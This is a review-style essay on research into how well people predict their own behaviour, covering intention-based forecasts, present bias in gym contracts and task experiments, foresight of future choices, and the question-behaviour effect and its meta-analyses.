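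There was also little evidence that people underestimate barriers. Three months after the first call, people in the telephone survey rated how much the barriers had actually affected them. On a ten-point scale, the average rating for obstacles was 6.0 in hindsight and 5.8 in advance, and for competing demands it was 6.5 and 6.3. As a group, people had expected about as much trouble as they met, but individuals predicted their own trouble poorly (the two ratings correlated at .23 for obstacles and .35 for competing demands). Poon and colleagues also tested whether a statistical model that combined each person's forecast with their barrier ratings could better predict who would finish. It was no more accurate than the forecast alone, which suggests that people had already allowed for the barriers they foresaw.

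That left the weight on intentions. For each person in the telephone survey, Poon and colleagues subtracted the outcome (1 for finished, 0 for unfinished) from the forecast, and related the difference to the strength of the person's intention, I, on a scale from 1 to 10. The line that fitted best was

forecast − outcome = 0.079 + 0.035 × I.

Forecasts were on average about 25 points too high at an intention rating of 5 and about 43 points too high at 10. People with stronger intentions finished more often, but their forecasts rose more than their completion rates did. The hardware store data were less clear because nearly 80% of the shoppers gave their intention the highest possible rating.

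This supports Koehler and Poon's account but leaves much unexplained. The line accounts for only 3% of the variation in the errors, although that figure was bound to be low because each outcome could only be 0 or 1. An error of 25 points is also large for people with only moderate intentions. They may have treated a moderate intention as roughly an even chance of acting, without considering how rarely people carry out such plans.

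The third study used a stronger reminder of what might interfere. University students rated their intention to give blood within about eight months and estimated the probability that they would. Some also went through lists of specific influences, such as forgetting about the clinic, being afraid of needles or going with a group of friends. The lists made them more willing to agree that such things might stop them. They averaged 5.43 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.69 for students who saw only a general statement. But rating these influences before forecasting did not lower the students' forecasts or make them rely less on their intentions. Each extra point of intention went with a forecast about 11 percentage points higher. The researchers did not check who gave blood, so the study covers only how people make forecasts.

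The evidence mostly suggests that participants heard "how strongly do you intend to?" and "how likely are you to?" as different questions. Forecasts correlated better than intentions with what people went on to do, at .36 compared with .22 among the shoppers. The difference in the telephone survey, .29 compared with .22, was in the same direction but could have been chance. People seem to know that a forecast should be more realistic than an intention, but their forecasts stay too close to their intentions.

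### Using the past

Recalling past behavior might help people predict themselves more than thinking harder about the future does. Osberg and Shrauger ran four studies on what people use to predict their own behavior. The first sorted the information people reported using into five categories. The next two, which used both correlations and experiments, found that it helps to consider one's dispositions and one's personal base rate, meaning how often one has done the same thing before. Someone predicting whether they will keep to a plan next week would therefore do better to recall how often they did so last month, and to ask whether they generally stick to such plans, than to consult how they feel when making the prediction.

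People usually expect to finish their own work sooner than they do, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy. The standard demonstration is by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994). In a study that The Psychologist describes, students finished their final-year theses an average of three weeks later than their "most realistic" estimate and a week later than their worst-case estimate. In later work, the same three researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50% and 99% certain to finish an assignment. Only 13% finished by the first date and 45% by the second.

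Buehler, Griffin and Ross also found that people were less likely to allow for obstacles and interruptions when predicting their own tasks than when predicting someone else's. Peetz, Buehler and Wilson (2010) later reduced the optimism by drawing people's attention to these problems, but the same approach had no effect in the hardware store and the telephone survey. Poon and colleagues suggest that their questions covered only the barriers that people could already identify as relevant to them, and that many others are unexpected. If so, a list of foreseeable problems is much less useful for prediction than a record of how long things took last time, because the record includes the delays that nobody foresaw.

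### Imagining a situation and facing it

In the studies so far, people forecast ordinary plans that they had weeks or months to carry out. Reactions to sudden or upsetting events are harder to forecast, and researchers usually study these forecasts by asking one group to imagine an event and staging it for another.

Dunning describes a study from a 2013 paper he wrote with Emily Balcetis. Students learned about an experiment in which a research assistant accidentally spills a box of jigsaw pieces. They said they would be about 90% likely to help pick them up, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other students to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of students helped when alone and 23% in a group.

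The students knew that people help less when others are present. They estimated the drop at 22 points, close to the actual 27, but didn't apply it to themselves. They also overestimated how often other people would help by more than 20 points in each condition, so people don't always predict others' behavior as accurately as they did in Epley and Dunning's studies.

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asks them three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people find them desirable. 62% said they would ask him why he wanted to know or tell him the question was inappropriate, and 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one question. The researchers then advertised a research assistant's job and interviewed 50 women who believed it was real. A male interviewer asked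 25 of them the harassing questions. All 25 answered every question, and those who challenged him mostly did so politely. The women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry, while those who went through it were more often afraid.

Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, even with a sample of only 25. If just 12% of such women would really refuse, a group of 25 would contain no refusals only about one time in 25. A better objection is that the women in the real interview wanted the job, so answering may have seemed sensible. That explains their behaviour but doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because the women who made them were also supposed to be imagining a job they had applied for.

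In *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009) compared how people responded to a racist remark with how others predicted they would respond. The 120 participants, none of them black, either sat in a room with a black actor and a white actor, or read about the scene or watched it on video. The black actor lightly bumped the white actor's knee on his way out, and in some versions the white actor made a racist remark after he had left. Participants in the room then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task, while the others predicted whom they would choose. Those who read about or watched the racist incident expected to be very upset, and fewer than a quarter predicted they would choose the white man. Those who were in the room when he made the remark showed little distress, and well over half chose him.

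*Let's Not, and Say We Would* (Crosby and Wilson, 2015), a study of 72 people, found much the same with a homophobic slur. Nearly half of those who imagined hearing it said they would confront the speaker, but none of those who actually heard it did. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one script or laboratory, though this study was also small and didn't exactly repeat the earlier one.

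The economist George Loewenstein attributes many such errors to a gap between calm and aroused states, which he calls the hot-cold empathy gap. When people are calm, they underestimate how much fear, pain, hunger or desire will change what they want. In a study of childbirth by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), women preferred to avoid anaesthesia when asked a month before labour. During active labour, many changed their minds, and a month after the birth their preferences had moved back. (Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting can produce similar reversals without any strong feeling.)

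If the gap explains bad forecasts, then making forecasters feel some of the relevant emotion should make their forecasts more realistic. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* by asking people whether they would give embarrassing public performances for money. People overestimated their willingness when the performance was hypothetical or some time away. Those whom the researchers made afraid or angry were less willing to agree to a distant performance. This is better evidence for Loewenstein's explanation than the interview study, in which fear accompanied silence but the researchers didn't vary fear separately.

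People sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) gave students a maths test on a computer with a supposed fault that let them cheat by looking at the answers. Other students read about the test and predicted how much they would cheat. Those who took it cheated less than the others had predicted. They were also more physiologically aroused, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Arousal may have held them back, perhaps because cheating felt worse than people can imagine in advance, but the statistical link doesn't rule out other causes.

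Together with the harassment study, this result suggests that the direction of the error depends on what the feeling missing from the forecast would make someone do. People who expected to speak up stay quiet because they fear a scene, and unease about cheating keeps people honest when they had expected to cheat. A general tendency to flatter oneself would explain the first error but not the second.

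### Who took part and what they forecast

Many of these studies used only North American students, and culture seems to affect how accurately people predict their own behaviour. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (Balcetis, Dunning and Miller, 2008) compared people from individualist cultures, which emphasise personal autonomy, with people from collectivist ones, which emphasise social roles and harmony. In one study, which Dunning describes, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later they had the chance to do so. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, were accurate on average. Both groups predicted their peers' behaviour accurately. The first group's error can't come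 from rounding a probability up to a yes, because the children predicted a number of sweets, and it can't be universal, because the second group didn't show it on average.

Most of the forecasts were also about things that people would like to have done. Someone who tells a researcher that she will buy a charity daffodil may be trying to make a good impression, or may feel that a decent person ought to say yes. These motives may not fully explain the optimism, since people in the telephone survey were as optimistic about a weekend away as about cleaning the garage, and a weekend away is unlikely to impress an interviewer. Forecasts of undesirable acts may be biased differently. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes experiments by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley which suggest that people see themselves mainly as less evil than others, rather than as holier.

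Several of the outcomes were self-reports too. The daffodil buyers, the shoppers and the people in the telephone survey all told the researchers what they had done, and some may have falsely said they bought a flower or finished a shelf. False claims would make the measured gap between forecast and action smaller than the real one. The forecast itself might also shrink the measured gap, if saying yes in the classroom made some students more likely to buy a daffodil a month later.

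## Experiments with paid choices: foreseeing one's own later decisions

Economists pay people for accurate forecasts of their own choices to try to separate honest error from a wish to look good. They also set up and record the later choices themselves, so they don't have to rely on self-reports. If people still forecast badly when they are paid for accuracy, they are probably mistaken about themselves.

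Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them another reason to match their behaviour to what they predicted, as *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2016) explains. Someone who has forecast that she will do forty tasks may do forty just to collect the bonus. If she expects this, she may also forecast a high number on purpose, to make herself work. Fedyk therefore offered only 10 to 40 cents for a correct forecast, and paid only half of the participants for accuracy. The results were much the same with and without payment, which suggests that few people changed their behaviour to fit their forecasts. However, bonuses this small may not have done much to discourage flattering forecasts either.

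### Present bias

Most of these experiments use a model in which people give extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with this present bias values a course of action at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the benefit or cost today and u₁, u₂ and so on are those of later days. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which reduces value at the same rate each day. The factor β applies once to everything later than now, and a person with a β of 1 has no present bias. In Ainslie's hyperbolic curve the discount rate keeps falling as the delay grows, whereas here it is high for the first day and constant after that. The examples below set δ to 1.

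Suppose Marta has a tedious form to fill in on Tuesday. Filling it in takes 6 units of effort that day and saves her 9 units of trouble on Wednesday, and her β is 0.6. On Monday both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so she discounts them to 3.6 and 5.4 and plans to fill in the form. On Tuesday the effort counts in full, at 6, while the benefit is still worth only 5.4 to her. She skips the form, although she has learned nothing new since Monday.

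Whether she foresees this depends on her estimate of her β, which economists write as β̂. On Monday she predicts Tuesday's decision by comparing 9β̂ with 6, so she expects to fill in the form if β̂ is above 2/3. If she thinks she has no present bias, she wrongly expects to fill it in. She makes the same mistake if β̂ is 0.7, even though she then recognises three quarters of her bias. If β̂ is 0.65, she correctly predicts that she won't fill it in, although she still slightly underestimates her bias. Economists call a person sophisticated if β̂ equals β, fully naive if β̂ is 1, and partially naive if β̂ is in between.

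Researchers therefore learn little from a single forecast about how well Marta knows herself. They can learn more by varying the reward. With a β of 0.6, she will fill in the form for any benefit above 10. If she believes her β is 0.8, she will predict that she fills it in for any benefit above 7.5. Her forecasts are wrong only for benefits between 7.5 and 10. A researcher who finds both thresholds can work out her actual β and the β she believes she has.

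Naivety can also change what people do. Suppose the benefit is 12 and Marta can fill in the form on any day. Doing it today is worth 0.6 × 12 − 6 = 1.2 to her, but doing it tomorrow seems to be worth 0.6 × (12 − 6) = 3.6. She puts it off, expecting to do it tomorrow, but the next day she makes the same calculation and puts it off again. If she knew she would otherwise keep putting it off forever, she would do it today, because 1.2 is better than nothing.

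### Gym contracts and tedious tasks

When people choose a contract, they sometimes risk money on a forecast of their own behavior. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) studied members of American health clubs. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit.

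The obvious explanation is that members chose the flat fee because they expected to go more often, but they may also have known they were lazy and wanted each extra visit to cost nothing. This second reason would be sophistication, and the contract alone can't rule it out. Researchers also can't measure awareness just by seeing who pays for a commitment, such as a penalty for missing a session. Cerrone et al. (2026) cite an experiment in which making people more aware of their present bias reduced their demand for commitment.

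A more direct method is to ask people what they will choose and then let them choose. The best-known experiment of this kind, *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), followed 100 people for seven weeks. Participants decided how many unpleasant transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted some of the decisions they would later make about immediate work. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives an estimated β of 0.83.

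Participants were largely unaware of this present bias when they made their predictions. In one version of the paper's abstract, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that participants understood 9–18% of it. If the true β is 0.83, people behaved as if they thought it was between about 0.97 and 0.985.

### Forecasts for oneself and for others

People might miss their own present bias because they don't know that anyone has it. Fedyk tested this by asking forecasters the same question about themselves and about other people, so there is a recorded answer to the question about people in general.

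The first test was an anonymous, unpaid survey of 57 accounting students at the University of San Francisco in January 2016. Each student had to choose a company to analyse, download its financial statements and email the choice to the instructor by 2 April. No two students could have the same company, which gave them a reason to choose early. On average, they predicted that they would send the email 22 days before the deadline and their classmates 9 days before. The actual average was 7 days, and about a quarter missed the deadline. The gap was about the same whether students made one of these predictions or both.

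Fedyk then ran a four-week laboratory experiment in which participants chose how many rounds of a dull task to do. They chose about 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate than when they chose in advance. They expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds in other people's choices and almost none in their own.

In the online experiment in the final version of the study, Fedyk (2025) estimated an actual β of 0.82. Participants' forecasts implied a β of 0.87 for other people and 1.03 for themselves, so they anticipated most of other people's present bias but none of their own. The students in the spilled-jigsaw study made a similar mistake.

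Some of the difference may have little to do with self-control. *Asymmetric Naïveté* reports that the people with the largest gaps tended to be too optimistic about how their enjoyment of the task and their free time would compare with other people's. Someone who expects a free afternoon and gets a busy one will do less work than she predicted, even if she knows her β exactly.

Cerrone et al. object that participants in both earlier experiments always received their pay after doing the work, so the estimates of awareness rely on assuming that people are equally biased about effort and money. In their own three-day experiment, everyone received all their pay on the third day, so pay was immediate for decisions made that day and delayed for earlier ones. Participants chose how many jobs to do, from 3 to 13, at wages of 1p to 9p per job, and each additional job required one more transcription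 task than the last.

The 80 people in the analysis assigned about 14% more tasks to future days than to the present, a difference of 4.2 tasks. Their predictions implied a difference of 3.1. They showed no clear present bias about money. The table compares the estimates from the three studies. The last column is (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), the share of the bias that people foresaw.

| Forecasts | Actual β | Believed β | Share of bias foreseen |
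|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin, own work | 0.83 | about 0.97 to 0.985 | 9–18% |
| Fedyk, own work | 0.82 | 1.03 | none |
| Fedyk, other people's work | 0.82 | 0.87 | 72% |
| Cerrone et al., own work | 0.70 | 0.80 | 67% |

The last row suggests some self-knowledge, but the estimate is imprecise. The difference between 0.70 and 0.80 could be due to chance, and so could the difference between 0.80 and 1, so the data fit both full awareness and none. The objection about money doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Cerrone et al. impose the older assumption on their own data, the share of the bias that people foresaw rises to about 90%, even further from the earlier findings. People may foresee their choices more easily over three days than over several weeks, but none of these experiments tested that.

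Cerrone et al. also found that people with more present bias about effort tended to predict more of it in themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.72. People may therefore have some idea of how present-biased they are compared with others, even if they get the level wrong. But some of this correlation is probably artificial, because the estimates of each person's actual and predicted bias come from one regression and share a baseline. An error in that baseline would shift both estimates in the same direction.

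### Misjudging an easy choice

A hard problem can also lead people to choose as if they were biased towards the present. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) suggest that mistakes caused by complexity would produce hyperbolic-looking choices even in people who discount at a constant rate. So it would help to know whether people can foresee a later decision that involves no temptation and has an easy right answer.

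Chakraborty and Kendall (2022), in *Noisy Foresight*, designed a task of this kind. Each participant starts with one dollar and can withdraw any part of it at a known return, such as $1.50 per dollar. The rest stays in a risky project, which is equally likely to offer a high return of $2.20 per dollar or a low return. After seeing the return, the participant can accept it or take $1 per dollar instead. The low return is never more than $1, so a sensible person will accept the high return and refuse the low one. Each dollar in the project is therefore worth $2.20 or $1 with equal probability, an average of $1.60, however bad the low return is.

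Chakraborty and Kendall varied the low return between $0 and $1 and checked whether people changed their investment. About 60% of the 214 people in the main analysis invested less when the low return was worse. When the second decision came, they almost never made the wrong choice. (The researchers had already excluded about 15% of participants for choosing the smaller amount of money more than twice.)

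Carelessness doesn't explain the result. In one part of the experiment, participants could invest in a lottery that would never pay less than the safe option and might pay more. The 44% who put everything into it presumably understood what they were doing. Nearly 90% of them invested less in the main task when the low return was worse. On one set of problems, they invested 75 cents on average when the low return was $1 and 49 cents when it was $0.

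### The noisy self

Chakraborty and Kendall compared several explanations, and the one that fitted best was what they call the noisy self model. In this model, people act as if their future self might choose wrongly, and think a mistake is more likely when the two options are close in value. The probability they give to choosing correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−νd)),

where d is the difference in value between the better and the worse option and ν measures how much that difference matters. If ν is 0, they expect their future self to toss a coin. If it is very large, they expect no mistakes.

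Someone with a ν of 1 who values each dollar at a dollar thinks she has a 73% chance of preferring $1 to nothing, but only a 57% chance of preferring $1 to 70 cents. So a dollar in the project seems worth about $1.33 to her when the low return is $0, $1.40 when it is 70 cents, and $1.46 when it is $1. These values rise with the low return because she thinks she might accept it. All three are below the safe $1.50, so she withdraws everything and gives up an investment that is actually worth $1.60.

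According to the model, participants in this task expected, on average, to choose correctly only about 75% of the time. They underestimated themselves, whereas most of the errors in earlier studies were overestimates. Some doubt was more reasonable in a version of the task with an extra stage, where participants chose wrongly at the middle stage more than a fifth of the time.

Chakraborty and Kendall infer the forecasts from people's investments, not from stated predictions. A person might invest less for another reason, for example because a return of zero looks alarming on the screen. The noisy self model fitted the investments better than both a model in which people ignore the $1 option and one in which they expect mistakes at a constant rate. But a good fit doesn't show that people had any conscious expectation about their own mistakes. Asking them directly would have been a useful check.

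The model fit better still when it allowed for cognitive discounting, which means giving less weight to payoffs at later stages even though all the money arrives at the same time. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, explain how this could happen in perfectly patient people. If people can only roughly estimate a future payoff by imagining it, they can reasonably rely partly on their general expectations. They will then often respond too little to future payoffs and look impatient.

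The combined model suggests that about 90% of participants imperfectly forecast their future actions and about 70% showed cognitive discounting. The University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, a 2026 account of the research, says instead that the two factors explained the behaviour of roughly 90% of participants. That is a different claim, because a model can assign somebody a small forecasting error without explaining much of what they do. The 90% also depends heavily on the model. Without cognitive discounting, the estimated share of rational participants was about 40 to 60%, depending on which explanation the researchers used. The simplest figure is the 60% of participants who reacted to a return they would never accept.

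### Whether experience helps

Participants in the main task faced twenty of these problems, so they repeatedly saw themselves refuse the low return. Even so, investment did not rise during the experiment, and at most about 3% of people clearly improved. Kendall told the university that participants "don't ever fold it back" to the first decision. They had enough evidence to take an outside view of themselves, but the task gave them no feedback that they had forecast badly.

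Experience does seem to help in some other settings. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026) studied contestants who also had trouble reasoning backwards from later decisions, and found that choices improved over the years they studied. But the contestants also had to think about their rivals, so the improvement may reflect better strategy more than better self-prediction.

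Payday loans provide stronger contrary evidence. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, the economists Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman (2022) asked customers of a large American lender how likely they were to borrow again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chances, but the other three quarters were right on average. The 103 experts surveyed for the study had expected the average borrower to be much too optimistic. Borrowers were willing to pay a premium for a reward they would receive only if they stayed out of debt, which suggests they knew they might give in to temptation.

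Forecasts that are right on average can still be wrong for individual borrowers, and the experienced borrowers may have differed from the others from the start. Still, a borrower who fails to clear a loan has to pay for it, which gives her a reason to notice that her forecast was wrong. Participants in the investment task lost money too, but they never saw what they would have earned by trusting themselves.

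Experience can only help if people remember it accurately. Cerrone et al. describe a 2023 study by Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky, which found that people who overstated how often they had gone to the gym were also less aware of their time inconsistency. A gym member who went four times last month but remembers going eight could base her choice of contract on what she remembers and still choose the wrong one.

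## Experiments on stating a prediction and talking oneself into acting

Most of the studies so far assume that predicting an action doesn't change it. Testing this requires a second group of people who face the same choice without first predicting what they will do. The psychologist Steven Sherman ran three such experiments for *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980).

Yamaguchi (山口, 2007), in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese paper on how asking about intentions affects behaviour, describes two such experiments in detail. In the better known one, callers rang people picked at random from a city's telephone directory and asked 46 of them to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Of these, 48% said they would. Three days later another caller, with no apparent connection to the first, made the actual request.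 Of those who had made a prediction, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of another 46 people who had received no earlier call.

The forecast of 48% was 44 points higher than the share of people who agreed when nobody had asked them for a prediction, but only 17 points higher than the share of forecasters who agreed. Sherman called such errors self-erasing. People who were asked for a prediction moved about three fifths of the way from the unprompted rate towards the forecast. Some of that shift may be because the first call also gave them three days to think about the charity.

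The essay experiment addresses that objection. Researchers asked female students to write in favour of banning male visitors from their halls of residence, whatever their own views. Of 21 women who had been told two weeks earlier that they might get such a request, 67% wrote the essay. Another 17 had been asked to predict what they would do, and only 29% expected to agree. When the researchers later made the request to the 15 of them they could reach, 33% agreed. Making a prediction thus made the women less likely to comply. The third experiment, in which callers asked people to sing the American national anthem over the telephone, had a similar result. People apparently underestimate how hard it is to refuse a stranger on the spot, but refuse more easily once they have said that they would.

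In the essay experiment, 14 of the 15 women did what they had predicted, a correlation of .85. The comparison group suggests that predicting itself produced some of this accuracy. Yamaguchi calculates that if predicting had made no difference, the correlation could not have exceeded .46, however well the women knew themselves, because far more of them would have written the essay than had expected to. The exact figures mean little with 15 women, but any study that asks everyone for a prediction and then counts how many came true cannot separate self-knowledge from the effect of predicting.

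### Asking people whether they will vote

Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues (1987), in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote*, tried the technique on a US presidential election. On the evening before polling day in 1984, callers rang students in halls of residence at Ohio State University and asked if they knew where and when to vote. The callers then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask one more question, which was whether the student expected to vote. All 32 students who heard this question said yes, and the callers asked them for their most important reason. According to county records, 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of those who had not heard the question. (These figures leave out four students who said they had voted elsewhere.)

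The evidence for the 25-point difference was weak. Greenwald and colleagues point out that the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a standard correction for small samples. Their parallel experiment on registering to vote found a smaller difference that could easily have been due to chance. The students who made a prediction also gave a reason for voting, so giving the reason might have caused the difference.

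Twelve years later, Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) collected all eleven tests they could find, published or not, in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*. The table shows ten of them.

| Action | People | Predicted they would | Did it after predicting | Did it without predicting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 36 | 29% | 33% | 67% | −34 |
| Singing on the telephone | 52 | 44% | 42% | 68% | −26 |
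| Volunteering for charity | 91 | 48% | 31% | 4% | +27 |
| Registering to vote, 1984 | 46 | 71% | 21% | 9% | +12 |
| Voting, 1984 | 56 | 100% | 87% | 62% | +25 |
| Voting, Senate race | 1,139 | 100% | 86% | 87% | −1 |
| Voting, local primary | 346 | 83% | 44% | 35% | +9 |
| Pledging money to a college | 390 | 53% | 46% | 46% | 0 |
| Using a health club within a week | 142 | 61% | 14% | 7% | +7 |
| Not cheating on a take-home quiz | 81 | 59% | 51% | 29% | +22 |

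The eleventh test followed lapsed members of the health club for six months. Those who had predicted whether they would attend went about ten times on average, and the others went about five times.

Spangenberg and Greenwald report an average correlation of .13 between making a prediction and acting in the expected direction. It rises to .205 without the studies of the Senate race and the college appeal. They excluded these studies because turnout in the Senate race was already so high that it could hardly rise, and the college's former students may have resented a question that seemed designed to get money from them. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results, and these were the two largest studies in the table. The three studies with more than 300 people found differences of −1, 0 and +9 points. The review's method of averaging also gave small studies more influence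 than usual. Weighting each study by its number of participants would lower the average correlation to about .07.

Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the Ohio experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate, and found no evidence that predicting raises turnout. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes the design in its summary, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*. Just before a presidential primary in March 2000, interviewers rang registered voters in a New England town and drew cards to decide what to ask. Some people predicted whether they would vote, some gave the most important reason for voting, some did both, and the rest answered only two questions about themselves. Turnout did not differ significantly between the four groups.

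The sample was 1,160 voters, according to J-PAL, about twenty times as many as in Ohio. Gerber and colleagues also looked for an effect among people who vote fairly often but not always, the only group whose turnout had clearly risen in the local primary in the table. In New England, predicting made no difference to them either. Two other studies failed to confirm that asking people about being "a voter" raises turnout more than asking them about voting, according to FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

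### Pooled results

Asking people to predict their own behaviour, or to state an intention about it, can change what they do. Psychologists now call this the question-behaviour effect. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 published tests of the effect, with about 55,000 participants in total. The average difference between questioned and unquestioned groups was 0.24 standard deviations (d = 0.24). If half the people in an unquestioned group act, an effect of this size means that about 61% of a questioned group do.

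The smaller studies tended to find larger effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. When Wood and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 18 results that seemed to be missing, the average effect fell to 0.15. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, a conference abstract by Wilding, Conner and colleagues, reports a similar average, 0.14, from 96 studies. Their later review, *The question-behaviour effect* (2016), pooled 94 tests and again found a small effect.

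*Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) included only randomised trials with health-related outcomes. The average effect across 43 trials with about 104,000 people was 0.06. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the average was −0.02. Registering plans in advance makes it harder to hide a null result or report only a favourable one.

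| Evidence | Average effect (d) | Share who act, if 50% would have acted unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 116 published tests | 0.24 | 61% |
| The same, adjusted for missing studies | 0.15 | 57% |
| Wilding and colleagues, 96 studies | 0.14 | 56% |
| Miles and colleagues, 43 randomised health trials | 0.06 | 53% |
| The same, 37 trials without registered plans | 0.09 | 54% |
| The same, 6 trials with registered plans | −0.02 | 49% |

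*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* is a commentary by Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) on a review of the same title by Wood and colleagues. Rodrigues and colleagues ask why the review found an effect of 0.29 on health behaviour when their own earlier review had found 0.09. Wood and colleagues had included studies that did not assign people to groups at random, and had classed giving blood as helping others rather than as health behaviour. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own studies in the same way, their figure rose to 0.14, which explains only part of the difference. They also note that researchers often test this effect within a larger study about something else, where the test is easy to leave out of the write-up if there is no effect.

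The six registered trials leave open whether predicting one's own behaviour has an effect. Most of them used questionnaires that covered many things besides what people expected to do. One asked only how much people drank. Two of the largest included questions about how much people would regret not acting, and Wood and colleagues found almost no effect in studies with such questions. None of the six was a large version of Sherman's telephone call.

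Unlike the earlier call experiment, the largest trial contacted both groups. All 39,538 participants were people in the United Kingdom due for bowel cancer screening, and all received a letter announcing it. Half also received a questionnaire, which did not raise the number who took the test. When the other group hears nothing, a question also works as a reminder, which can raise participation without anyone predicting anything. Rodrigues and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare sending people questions with simply reminding them.

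The effect also depends on the setting. In the review by Wood and colleagues, it averaged 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 outside them, and 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other people. It shrank as the delay between question and action grew, and it was about zero for risky or undesirable behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 for questions that asked for a prediction and 0.12 for questions about intentions, though the latter could be due to chance. It isn't clear that asking for predictions changes behaviour more than asking about intentions, because the difference between the two averages could also be due to chance, and studies that asked for predictions usually measured the behaviour sooner.

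Yamaguchi points out that all these averages could miss one kind of influence. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 50 would say yes if asked whether they will act, and 50 would say no. If nobody asks, 30 of the first 50 and 20 of the second 50 act. If answering makes people more likely to do what they said, those numbers might become 35 and 15. The total is still 50, so a comparison with an unquestioned group finds no effect, even though the correlation between answers and actions has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. Researchers cannot easily detect this change, because they don't know what the unquestioned people would have answered.

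### Why a question might change behaviour

Many researchers explain the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's actions and beliefs conflict. Someone who predicts that she will give blood is reminded both that she ought to and that she never has, and giving blood would relieve the discomfort. Wood and colleagues describe mixed evidence. An exercise that reduces dissonance weakened the effect in one experiment, but in another, people who care a lot about being consistent were no more affected than anyone else.

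A rival explanation is that the question brings a person's existing attitude to mind, and that people act on attitudes they have in mind. If so, asking should discourage people who dislike the behaviour, and some studies have found this. But an attitude brought to mind by a questionnaire should soon fade, whereas one study found effects up to twelve months later. Sherman thought that people imagine doing what they predict, and that imagining it then guides what they do.

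Commitment might also explain the effect, since people may feel bound by what they have told someone. Sherman tried to rule this out by using a second caller who seemed to know nothing of the first. In the review by Wood and colleagues, the effect was 0.22 when an experimenter asked the questions in person or by telephone and 0.24 when the questions were written or online, which does not support an explanation based on commitment to another person. Yamaguchi found otherwise in his own study, where he asked students whether they would attend the next week's class. Answering changed attendance noticeably when an interviewer asked, but not when students filled in a form in a group, even if they put their names on it.

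Wood and colleagues tried to test these explanations by having raters judge, for each of the 116 tests, how uncomfortable participants would feel if they broke their word, how favourable their attitudes were likely to be and how easily they could picture the act. The effect was no larger where raters expected more discomfort. It was smaller for acts that were easier to picture, the opposite of what the imagination account predicts. The attitude ratings were related to the size of the effect in the predicted direction, but they explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies. Raters' guesses about people they never met are a crude measure, so these results don't refute any of the explanations. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* treats the number of proposed explanations as evidence that the effect is theoretically complex, but it might also be a sign that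 there is little effect to explain.

### Questions and advice addressed to oneself

In all of these experiments, someone else asks the question. Wood and colleagues even excluded studies that told people to "ask yourself" something without inviting an answer. Their figures therefore provide little evidence about verbal self-persuasion, which means deliberately addressing statements or arguments to oneself to bring about an action. An example is Marta muttering "come on, take the stairs" at the lift doors when nobody has asked her anything.

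Senay, Albarracín and Noguchi (2010) had students write either the question "Will I" or the statement "I will" over and over, supposedly for a study of handwriting. Those who wrote the question then solved more anagrams. In another experiment, students who wrote the question reported stronger intentions to exercise.

Dolcos and Albarracin (2014), in *The inner speech of behavioral regulation*, studied whether addressing oneself as "you" helps. In the clearest of their three experiments, 143 students could choose to work on a set of anagrams. Before starting, some wrote ten pieces of advice to themselves, beginning every sentence with "you" or every sentence with "I". The "you" group solved 17.6 anagrams on average, the "I" group 15.6 and a group that wrote nothing 15.5. The "you" group also enjoyed the task more and was keener to do something similar again. In another experiment, students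 who advised themselves as "you" intended to exercise for 12.6 hours over the next two weeks, and those who used "I" for 10.3 hours.

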